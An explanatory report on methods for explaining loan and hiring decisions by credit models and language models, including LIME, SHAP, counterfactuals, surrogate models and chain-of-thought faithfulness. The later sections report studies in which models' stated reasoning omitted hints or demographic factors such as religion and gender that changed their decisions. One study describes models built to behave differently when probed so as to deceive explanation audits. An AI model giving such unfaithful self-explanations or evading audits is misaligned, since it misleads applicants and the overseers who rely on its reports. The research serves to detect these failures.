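Most of these obstacles shrink when a lender trains its own credit model on a cloud platform. It has the training data, so it can choose a relevant reference case. It can keep the model and the data preparation code, rerun an old application, and see the unrounded score. It can also test as many altered applications as it wants, paying only for computing power. If it can't explain a complex model well enough, it can train a scorecard instead.

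The main platforms have offered built-in tools for these explanations, but two are winding theirs down:

| Platform | What the tool does | Current status |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Vertex Explainable AI | Calculates attributions and, for some neural networks, finds similar training examples | Deprecated on 16 March 2026; shuts down on 16 March 2027 |
| Amazon's SageMaker Clarify | Calculates attributions for single predictions and for the whole model | Closed to new customers since 30 July 2026; existing customers can continue |
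| Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard | Calculates attributions from a second model that imitates the original | Available in Azure Machine Learning |

Customers can replace some of what they lose with free tools. Google Cloud directs them to SHAP and LIME, which produce post-hoc explanations. AWS's *Clarify availability change* also recommends SHAP, which Clarify uses for its calculations. AWS offers a separate service for evaluating language models but warns that the service doesn't replace explanations for conventional predictive models.

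Microsoft gives the approval or rejection of a loan application as an example of a decision its dashboard can explain. The dashboard calculates attributions from an imitation of the model, so they can be wrong wherever the imitation behaves differently from the original. A lender that trained the original can compare the two on as many applications as it likes.

AWS's *Credit risk prediction and explainability with Amazon SageMaker* shows another advantage of controlling the whole process. It combines the data preparation and a credit-risk model into one system, then calculates attributions for the system's predictions. A lender could do the same to give reasons based on the facts on the application form, which an applicant will recognise more easily than converted values.

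Even if a lender trains the model itself, attributions alone can't establish whether the model is fair or of sound quality, according to Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*. The lender should also keep its own copy of the model, because when Google shut down an older prediction service in April 2025, it deleted the models customers had stored there.

Customising a closed language model brings few of these benefits. The customer supplies training examples, but OpenAI keeps the weights and shuts down the customised version when it shuts down the base model. OpenAI is also closing its self-service customisation programme, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

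### Decisions by several models or agents

Explaining one model may not explain the decision. Jankov and Piernot describe AI-assisted decisions as chains of models, data sources, software, business rules and human actions, often controlled by different companies.

Suppose the language model mistakes a one-off transfer to a relative for a monthly loan repayment. The vendor's software then calculates a debt ratio of 50% instead of 35%, the credit model lowers the score, and the lender's cut-off rule refuses the loan. An attribution for the credit model would correctly identify the debt ratio as the main reason for the low score. But the applicant needs to know that the ratio was wrong, and the attribution doesn't show that the language model misread the statement.

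AI agents can plan and carry out several steps on their own, which makes it harder to reconstruct how a decision was reached. OpenAI's multi-agent feature lets one GPT-5.6 model divide a task among several others and combine their results into an answer. Two applications sent to the same product could therefore go through different steps. To find the mistake about the transfer, someone would need the bank statement, the figures the language model extracted from it, and the debt ratio the software passed to the credit model.

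## Can a decision be explained from inputs and outputs alone?

A lender with black-box access can partly explain a refusal by sending the vendor's model altered applications and comparing the scores. The lender can estimate how much each input lowered the score relative to a reference case, or look for a change that would have led to approval. These two methods can point to different inputs, and the estimates depend on which reference case the lender picks.

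Suppose the vendor's model calculates the score as follows:

Score = 600 + 2 × income (in thousands) − debt ratio (in %) − 20 × missed payments

The model deducts another 30 points if the applicant has a debt ratio above 40% and has missed at least one payment. The lender, which doesn't know the formula, approves scores of 620 or more.

An applicant with an income of 30,000, a debt ratio of 50% and two missed payments scores 600 + 60 − 50 − 40 − 30 = 540, so the lender refuses the loan. The typical applicant has an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 30% and no missed payments, and scores 650. To explain the gap of 110 points, the lender can mix the two applications and send every combination to the model:

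| Inputs taken from the refused applicant | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 0 | 650 |
| Income | 30 | 30 | 0 | 630 |
| Debt ratio | 40 | 50 | 0 | 630 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 30 | 2 | 610 |
| Income, debt ratio | 30 | 50 | 0 | 610 |
| Income, missed payments | 30 | 30 | 2 | 590 |
| Debt ratio, missed payments | 40 | 50 | 2 | 560 |
| All three | 30 | 50 | 2 | 540 |

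The simplest method changes one input of the refused application at a time to its typical value, which takes four queries. A typical income adds 20 points, a typical debt ratio adds 50, and a clean payment record adds 70. These add up to 140 points, but the gap is only 110. The method counts the 30-point deduction twice, because fixing either the debt ratio or the missed payments removes it. LIME and Shapley values handle such combined effects differently.

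### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It imitates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the method, which works like this for the refused loan:

1. The lender creates altered versions of the application by replacing some of the applicant's inputs, here with the typical values.
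2. It sends each version to the vendor's model and records the score.
3. It gives more weight to versions that are closer to the real application.
4. It finds the sum of separate input effects that best fits the weighted scores, usually keeping only a few inputs.

In mathematical terms, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² and π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

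Here f is the vendor's model, z is an altered application, and D is the distance between z and the real application. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity to keep the explanation short. The width σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

With three inputs, the lender can use all eight versions in the table. Suppose it halves a version's weight for each replaced input. The best-fitting simple model then starts at 663.3 points and subtracts 20 for the applicant's income, 40 for their debt ratio and 60 for their missed payments. The lender would therefore give missed payments as the main reason. The model scores the applicant at 543.3 instead of 540 because separate effects can't fully reproduce a deduction that depends on two inputs together.

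Halving the weight for each replaced input was an arbitrary choice. If the lender cut it to a tenth instead, the effects would be about −47 for debt and −67 for missed payments. With equal weights, they would be −35 and −55. Missed payments have the larger effect each time, but with other models a choice like this can reverse an effect's direction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) fits straight lines to a curved score function with a single input. At the same point, the line slopes up or down depending on how wide a range is fitted. An applicant could therefore be told either that a higher value helps or that it hurts, based on the same model and method.

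Real applications have too many inputs to test every combination, so LIME uses a random sample of 5,000 versions by default. At 15 cents a query, the price in the earlier bank-statement example, one explanation would cost $750. A conventional credit model may be far cheaper to query. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty, since a different random sample can produce a different explanation.

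LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro's team used it on a model that sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity. The model was 94% accurate on test data, but LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". A lender could find a similar flaw in a model that reads letters from employers. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may behave so irregularly near the case that no simple weighted sum can represent it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the sampled outputs and showing that figure to the user. A lender should do this before relying on the result.

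### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values split the 30-point deduction between the debt ratio and the missed payments. The method turns the typical application into the refused one by changing one input at a time, and averages each input's effect over every possible order. If the debt ratio changes before the missed payments, it lowers the score by 20 points and the missed payments lower it by 70, because the deduction applies only once both have changed. In the reverse order, missed payments take off 40 points and debt takes off 50. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so the averages are −35 for debt and −55 for missed payments. Income takes off 20 points in every order. The three values add up to −110.

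The general formula for the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is a set of inputs that the lender has already switched, s is the number of inputs in it, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the resulting score. The sum covers every set that excludes i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For missed payments, the calculation is

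(1/3 × −40) + (1/6 × −40) + (1/6 × −70) + (1/3 × −70) = −55

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this idea in a method called SHAP. They proved that among explanations that add up separate effects, only Shapley values have three properties:

- The effects add up to the difference between the model's output and the starting value.
- An input that is missing from the case gets no effect.
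- If the model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution doesn't fall.

LIME's result for the refused loan lacks the first property, since its effects add up to −120.

In Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP, Lundberg and Lee use LIME's procedure but replace its arbitrary weights with ones that produce Shapley values. An altered application gets a weight of (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)], where s is now the number of inputs taken from the applicant and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose them. With three inputs, each of the six mixed applications gets a weight of 1/3. The two unmixed ones get infinite weight, which forces the simple model to match 650 and 540 exactly.

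An exact calculation for n inputs takes 2ⁿ queries, so SHAP software estimates the values from a sample, typically of about 500 queries. Grouping inputs also reduces the number of queries. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts the data in a credit application into six groups, which takes 64 model evaluations per reference case. However, a bad result for the group on revolving credit, such as credit cards, doesn't show whether the problem was high use, a high balance or a low limit. A lender that must give specific reasons would need to examine the individual inputs in the group.

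Mixed applications can also be unrealistic. Few real applicants may have both two missed payments and a low debt ratio, so the vendor's model may have had few such cases to learn from. Practical versions of SHAP often assume that inputs vary independently, so their attributions can depend on how the model scores combinations that rarely occur.

### Changing the reference case changes the main reason

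The Shapley values above compare the refused applicant with a typical one. The lender could instead use as the comparison someone who barely passed, with an income of 60,000, a debt ratio of 50% and one missed payment. That person scores 600 + 120 − 50 − 20 − 30 = 620.

| Input | Against the typical applicant | Against the applicant who barely passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | −60 |
| Debt ratio | −35 | 0 |
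| Missed payments | −55 | −20 |
| Total gap | −110 | −80 |

The main reason is now income. Debt has no effect because the two applicants' debt ratios are equal, and the 30-point deduction cancels out because it applies to both.

Both columns are correct. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes Shapley values as explaining why the model produced this output rather than the reference output. It adds that if the reference is the model's average output, there may be no realistic case with that output. The explanation would then compare an applicant's result with one that no realistic applicant would receive.

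The reference should therefore depend on what the applicant wants to know, as *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues. Someone who asks "why was I refused?" presumably wants to be compared with people the lender approved. *Do not explain without context* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion with an invented loan model in which most past customers defaulted. The average score mainly reflected the defaulters, so comparing applicants with customers who repaid gave more useful advice.

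The choice of comparison matters even among people who barely passed. Another such person has an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 60% and no missed payments, and also scores 620. Compared with this person, the refused applicant loses 20 points for income and 70 for missed payments but gains 10 for debt. Averaging the two comparisons gives −40 for income, +5 for debt and −45 for missed payments, so missed payments narrowly become the main reason again.

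Using many approved applicants makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the lender must still decide whom to include and how to weight them. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* points out that attributions can add up perfectly without showing that the reference was appropriate. In the United States, Regulation B's two comparison groups leave lenders some choice, so it would be sensible to fix the reference group in advance, because a lender that chose it after seeing the results could pick the group that produced the least embarrassing reason.

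Other technical choices also affect attributions. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several versions of the method that treat absent inputs differently and can give different answers. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping values can change the result. In its example, a person's age seems important when it is recorded as 30, which is unusually low in that dataset, but less important when it is recorded as "under 50", which is common. The prediction is the same in both cases.

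Attributions can also shift when a vendor retrains its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models built on credit card data from Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors of default kept fairly stable rankings, but some others moved a lot. The study used one dataset and one type of model, so it can't show how common this is. If the pattern holds more widely, a lender can trust a dominant first reason on a notice more than the third or fourth.

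### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation, such as "with an income of 70,000, you would have been approved", needs no reference case. Wachter's team proposed giving people such statements because they can be useful without any understanding of the model. Their search looks for an altered application x′ that reaches the target score while changing as little as possible. It solves

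min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, f(x′) the altered application's score, y′ the target score and d the distance between the two applications. The search raises λ step by step, which makes missing the target more and more costly, until the score is close enough.

The lender needs a common scale to compare a change in income with a change in missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the median, and adding the results to get a total distance. A change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. This distance also favours explanations that alter only a few inputs.

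Suppose the deviation is 10,000 for income, 10 percentage points for debt and one for missed payments. Some possible changes for the refused applicant are:

| Change | New score | Decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 610 | Refused | 2 |
| No missed payments, income of 35,000 | 620 | Approved | 2.5 |
| Income of 50,000, debt ratio of 40% | 620 | Approved | 3 |
| Income of 70,000 | 620 | Approved | 4 |
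| Debt ratio of 0% | 620 | Approved | 5 |

The nearest counterfactual is no missed payments with an income of 35,000. But if the deviation for missed payments were 0.5, its distance would be 4.5, and an income of 50,000 with a debt ratio of 40% would become the nearest. If more than half of all applicants had no missed payments, the deviation would be zero and the formula would divide by zero, so the lender would need a different scale.

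The number of queries needed to find a counterfactual depends on the search method and the number of inputs. Wachter's team used a standard optimiser that relies on gradients. The lender can't calculate these directly for a hosted model, but it can try combinations of inputs instead. Testing nine incomes, six debt ratios and three numbers of missed payments takes 162 queries. Trying ten values for each of ten inputs would take ten billion, so with many inputs the lender has to search more selectively and may miss the nearest counterfactual. If it only wants to know what income would be enough, and the score always rises with income, it can keep halving the range of possible incomes and find the answer to the nearest thousand in about seven queries.

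Wachter's team tried the search on a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, entrance exam score and race. With a poorly chosen distance measure, the search changed one student's previous grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. It also gave race meaningless fractional values until the researchers allowed only the two values in the data. With a better distance measure, the results made sense and revealed that, for the Black students in the example, the changes that led to an average prediction included being white.

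Such a result is evidence that a model's output depends on race. But a counterfactual that leaves out race doesn't show that the output is independent of race, because each counterfactual shows only some of the inputs that mattered. A lender therefore can't clear a vendor's model of discrimination just because the explanations given to its customers never mention race.

### Why the biggest reason may not lead to approval

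Missed payments accounted for most of the gap between the refused applicant's score and the typical applicant's, and income accounted for the least. Yet clearing the missed payments would still leave the applicant ten points short of the cut-off, while a high enough income alone would be enough. The results differ because an attribution divides the gap between the two scores among the inputs, while a counterfactual identifies a change that would bring the applicant's score up to the cut-off. A lender that gives "missed payments" as the main reason describes the gap accurately but could mislead an applicant who takes it as advice.

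*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) uses the term "reasons without recourse" for this problem, in which the explanation highlights inputs but changing them would not lead to approval. It proposes choosing reasons by how likely a person is to reach the desired outcome by changing each input. That would give applicants better advice, but it could leave out an input that counted heavily against them and can't be changed. They may still want to know about that input, especially if it was recorded incorrectly.

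A counterfactual can also be correct but useless. Hardly anyone can raise their income from 30,000 to 70,000 in order to get a loan. Nobody can undo a missed payment, although it may eventually drop off the record. The lender can exclude impossible changes from the search, but it has to decide which changes are realistic, and that varies between people.

Treating inputs as independent can make the advice wrong as well as impractical. If the debt ratio is yearly debt payments divided by income, the applicant pays 15,000 a year. A higher income would lower the ratio and could remove the 30-point deduction. With the same debts and missed payments, an income of 47,000 gives a ratio of about 32% and a score of about 622. The applicant therefore needs a raise of 17,000, rather than the 40,000 the simple counterfactual gives.

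Wachter and colleagues accept that their method ignores such connections. They argue that it still helps people check their data for errors, and that an accurate model of cause and effect would be very hard to build and explain. Their defence is reasonable if the applicant wants to contest the decision. If one payment was recorded by mistake, the lender only has to correct that figure and run the application again. For advice about the future, lenders should at least account for inputs they calculate from one another.

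Offering several counterfactuals would help, since an applicant who can't earn more may be able to pay off debt. DiCE, a popular tool, searches for a varied set, but it starts from random points and so may return different sets for the same person. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) gave DiCE and LIME the lowest of five ratings for stability, and SHAP the second highest. The ratings are their judgements of the published literature, not new measurements.

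### Decisions based on text

If a language model reads a letter from the applicant's employer, the lender can delete each word in turn and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer falls. This takes one query for the full letter and one for each word, so a 400-word letter takes 401 queries. The method has the same weakness as changing one loan input at a time. If the letter mentions a redundancy twice, deleting either mention may change nothing, so neither would seem important.

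Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested how stable these explanations are. The researchers work for Workday, an HR and finance software company. They made small changes to film reviews and news articles, such as typing errors, deleted words and paraphrases, and checked whether the explanation still ranked the same word as most important. The test covered 64,800 cases and two kinds of model. Encoder models, such as BERT, turn a whole text into numbers and are often used to sort documents into categories. Decoder models, such as Llama, generate text.

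The top word changed in 47% of cases for the encoder models and 12.5% for the decoder models. The kind of edit made a large difference:

| Edit | Encoder models | Decoder models |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 83% | 20% |
| Reordering nearby words | 69% | 22% |
| Synonyms or paraphrases | About 3% | About 2% |

Some of the changes after deletions were unavoidable, because deleting the most important word has to change the explanation. But the encoder models' overall rate stayed near 47% even among cases where the model's answer remained the same. A lender could therefore reach the same decision about two nearly identical letters and highlight different words as the reason. In a smaller comparison on BERT, LIME's top word changed in 74% of cases, against 59% for word removal.

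Size could account for much of the difference between the decoder and encoder models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the decoder design is better. The decoders had at least 7 billion weights and the encoders at most 125 million, and the largest decoder was the most stable of the decoders. A stable method may still be unfaithful, since it could highlight the same wrong word every time.

The test also relied on access that lenders may not have. Zhang and colleagues ran the models themselves and used the probability of each answer, which OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't return while reasoning is on. For a lender that sees only "approve" or "refuse", deleting most words would have no visible effect.

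### When the lender can't send queries

Sometimes the lender can't test altered applications, for example because the vendor has retired the model or looks up missed payments in its own records. If the lender still has thousands of past applications with their scores, it can train a second model, called a surrogate or mimic, to predict the vendor's scores from those applications. It can then run SHAP or LIME on the surrogate as often as it likes.

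Using a surrogate adds a source of error. SHAP may describe the surrogate poorly, and the surrogate may reach the same results as the vendor's model for different reasons, like the two credit models with identical model cards. For example, if the past applicants with missed payments were exactly those with high debt, the lender's records couldn't show which of the two the vendor's model penalises.

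*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this problem in a well-known investigation. In 2021, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology companies, examined whether Amazon ranked its own brands above competing products. Its journalists couldn't query Amazon's ranking system, so they collected pairs of products from search results and trained a surrogate to predict which product in each pair would come first. They then used SHAP to explain the surrogate.

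Rawal's team repeated the analysis with five surrogates. Two were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and three were versions of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. All had similar accuracy, but they relied on different inputs:

| Surrogate | Accuracy | Amazon brand | Sold by Amazon | Number of reviews | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Markup's random forest | 69% | 85.3% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
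| Random forest with default settings | 69% | 25.5% | 8.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 65.0% | 17.7% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Logistic regression, L1 version | 72% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, L2 version | 69% | 58.7% | 24.5% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The last four columns show each input's share of the total importance. Importance is measured differently for random forests and logistic regression, so it's fairest to compare models of the same type. The two random forests were equally accurate, but Amazon's brands accounted for 85% of the importance in one and about 26% in the other. In the second, a column of random numbers accounted for almost as much, though it can't have influenced Amazon's rankings. SHAP explanations of the surrogates also varied.

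The Markup's main finding holds, because all five surrogates ranked being an Amazon brand as the most important reason. The lower-ranked reasons are much less certain, and Amazon could dispute them by presenting an equally accurate surrogate that ranks them differently. A lender that uses a surrogate should therefore train several and rely only on reasons that most of them support. It should also check how often the surrogates predict correctly, since even the best of these five got more than a quarter of the test cases wrong.

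### The "Rule of Thumb" method

Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative to counterfactual search that needs only recorded inputs and outputs. Their method measures how much knowing an input's value improves a guess about the model's output. If applicants score 600 on average but those with two missed payments average 540, learning that an applicant missed two payments lowers the best guess of their score by 60 points.

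The method learns such an adjustment for every input by fitting

C(x) ≈ F(Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G)

C(x) is the recorded output, G is the best guess with no information about the case, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the adjustment for the value of input j. F converts the sum to a probability for yes-or-no decisions and leaves it unchanged for scores. During training, the method hides inputs at random, so the sum has to give a reasonable guess from the remaining inputs. The adjustments serve as the explanation.

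After training, the method produces each new explanation almost instantly. In a test on 101 Indian court cases, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds on an ordinary computer and each further one took less than 0.1 milliseconds, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per case. The new method also agreed slightly better than SHAP with law students about which passages mattered, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.74 for SHAP and 0.47 for a random method. But the students explained the judgments, not the model, so this agreement is weak evidence that the method's explanations are faithful to the model.

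In a stronger test, the researchers built models to deceive explanation methods. One model decided on loans by gender alone but behaved differently when it received the artificial applications that LIME and SHAP create. LIME and SHAP never ranked gender as the most important input, but Rule of Thumb always did because it used only real applications. That could make Rule of Thumb useful to someone who distrusts the vendor.

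In the Amazon audit, the method also put Amazon's brands first, and it often ranked "sold by Amazon" second. The researchers present that second ranking as a new insight that the surrogates had missed. That is true of The Markup's surrogate, but two of the three logistic regressions in their own table also rank it second. Rule of Thumb doesn't fully avoid the problem of choosing a surrogate either, because it is itself a model fitted to recorded outputs. Its answers are consistent partly because its form is fixed. That form adds up separate effects, so it can't fully represent a rule like the 30-point deduction for high debt combined with missed payments.

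Rule of Thumb also measures something different from SHAP. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, being 30 lowered the predicted risk according to Rule of Thumb but raised it according to SHAP. An input can help predict a model's output without affecting it. If low-income applicants tend to live in certain postcodes, Rule of Thumb could rate postcode as important even if the vendor's model never receives it. This would help a lender look for patterns that disadvantage certain neighbourhoods, but "postcode" would be a false reason to give the applicant.

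## Can a language model give the reasons for its own decision?

The methods in the previous section infer reasons by comparing inputs and outputs. A deployer that uses a general language model to screen, rank or summarise cases can also ask the model why, and will get a fluent answer within seconds. That answer may be right, but the model generates it as new text, and nothing ensures that it matches what led to the decision.

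### How a model produces a reason

Suppose a lender asks a language model to decide on a loan application, gets the answer "refuse" and then asks why. The model generates its reply from the text so far, which includes the application, the refusal and the question. It doesn't look up a log of which facts mattered. If the lender gave the model the same application and a loan officer's refusal in a new session, the model would explain the officer's decision just as readily.

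*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers compared a model's explanation with its internal computation. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a calculation with something like a memorised table for adding numbers near 36 and 60. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but did not mention the table.

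Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning can influence the decision because the model generates its answer from all the text before it. A justification written after the decision can't have influenced it.

Even the reasoning a model writes before a decision may not influence that decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task, and that models sometimes continue "performative" reasoning long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links how much written reasoning influences an answer to the difficulty of the task. Rejecting a job applicant who lacks a required licence is easy, so a page of reasoning before the rejection may have contributed little to it.

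### Hints that change the answer

To test whether a model's reasoning leaves something out, researchers can plant a cue that changes its answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts whose example multiple-choice questions all had the correct option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, which reduced their accuracy by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints such as "the answer is C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that influenced its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

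Those models are now old, but researchers still use the method. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with published weights on 498 exam questions and six kinds of misleading hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the share of cases in which its reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

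In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for keywords related to the hint:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme example, with the keywords appearing in its reasoning in 93% of 819 cases but never in its visible answers. These figures are approximate because a keyword search can miss paraphrases. Still, a deployer that reads only the visible answer could miss many influences that appear in the reasoning.

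Adding misleading hints to exam questions is an artificial test, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that such tests can overstate the problem of unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions without hints and found much lower rates, from 0.04% to 13% depending on the model.

A LessWrong post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*..., found that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, disclosed incorrect hints more faithfully than correct ones. If the same is true of other influences, a deployer may be least likely to notice an irrelevant factor when it pushes the model towards a decision that is easy to defend.

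### Unstated factors in loan decisions

The most relevant evidence for lenders comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on decisions about 2,500 synthetic loan applications, as well as on hiring and university admissions. The models were Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers changed one characteristic of an application at a time and looked for significant changes in approval rates. They called a factor unstated if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

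Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. A loan officer who read either explanation alone would have seen a normal financial argument.

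Five of the seven models favoured women without giving gender as a reason, and three favoured applicants whose English seemed better. The unstated effects in the loan test were small, at 1.5 to 6 percentage points, but they could change thousands of decisions for a lender with 100,000 applications. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that an unstated factor isn't necessarily unfair, and that their edits may sometimes have changed more than the intended characteristic.

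### What vendors let customers see

A deployer often can't read a model's full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared vendors' documentation in May 2026 and found that OpenAI returned only summaries. Google displayed a model's thinking in its Agent Studio console but sent customers' software an encrypted signature. Anthropic returned reasoning in separate blocks, but according to the LessWrong post, its newer models provide only a summary.

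A summary is another step where information can be lost. If the reasoning mentions an applicant's name but the summary doesn't, the deployer can't tell. The deployer should at least save the summary with the decision, since a later request may produce different reasoning. A deployer that runs a model with published weights on its own computers can keep the full reasoning.

Even a model's full written reasoning may cover less of its computation in future. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

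### What stated reasons are good for

Stated reasons can still contain useful information about a model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made a prediction about a case, such as whether an employee would leave a company, and explained its prediction. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer in a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation.

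The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. For example, if predictions were 80% accurate without an explanation, eliminating a fifth of the errors would raise accuracy to 84%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own behaviour that an outside observer lacks.

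However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own decisions help people predict its behaviour. They also make people more confident, which is a drawback when the explanation is misleading.

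A loan officer can also check a stated reason against the file. Suppose the language model in the earlier example, which misread a bank transfer, writes that the applicant "repays a loan every month". The loan officer can look at the bank statement and find the mistake, which an attribution wouldn't reveal.

Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of the model's later behaviour. This is the vendor's own assessment, and reasoning can match what a model does next without including all the causes.

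### Testing the reason for a rejected job application

A deployer can test a stated reason with only black-box access to the model. It changes the factor given as the reason and checks whether the decision changes, then does the same with a factor that wasn't given.

Suppose an employer's language model rejects a woman for a job as a team leader and gives "no management experience" as the reason. The employer submits four versions of her CV, 50 times each to allow for random variation:

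| Version of the CV | Interviews recommended, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original | 5 |
| Three years of management experience added | 41 |
| Another woman's name | 6 |
| A man's name | 20 |

Management experience makes a large difference, which supports the stated reason. But the man's name also raises the number of interviews from 5 to 20, while another woman's name hardly changes it. The stated reason therefore seems true but incomplete.

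Changing the name on one CV can't establish a general pattern. The employer could submit each of 400 past CVs twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. Suppose the model recommends interviews for both versions of 150 CVs and neither version of 210. For the other 40, it recommends only the man's version 28 times and only the woman's 12 times. If gender made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The employer should then read the reasons the model gave for those 40 pairs. If they hardly ever mention gender, the employer can't rely on the model's explanations to reveal gender bias.

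The test can also be misleading. If the applicant lacks a required licence too, adding management experience to her CV won't get her an interview, even though the lack of experience was a real reason for her rejection. The employer would have to add both. An impressive enough addition might get any applicant an interview, so the employer should add a normal amount of experience, not 20 years at a famous company.

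Changing a name without changing anything else is difficult. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and gave them to five older models, including GPT-4o-mini. On average, the models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. But those versions also used different descriptions, such as "decisive" instead of "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior HR expert.

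The employer should therefore use exactly the same instructions as in its real hiring process. That includes the request for reasons, because asking for an explanation can affect a model's predictions, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes.

It also can't rely on tests of other models or jobs. Arcuschin and colleagues found hiring decisions that favoured women, while Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested 80 Indian names on each CV and found no overall effect, but some signs of differences for particular combinations of model and job.

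The employer can also ask the model what change would reverse its decision, then make that change and run the case again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this method on ten models with published weights. Earlier research cited by Arcuschin and colleagues found that models often propose changes that are too large or too small to work, so the employer should test a suggestion before passing it on to an applicant.

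### Is a plausible reason enough?

Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, calls an explanation plausible if its audience finds it understandable and convincing. Regulation B and the CJEU both require an account of what actually led to the decision, so a plausible reason that did not affect the decision meets neither standard.

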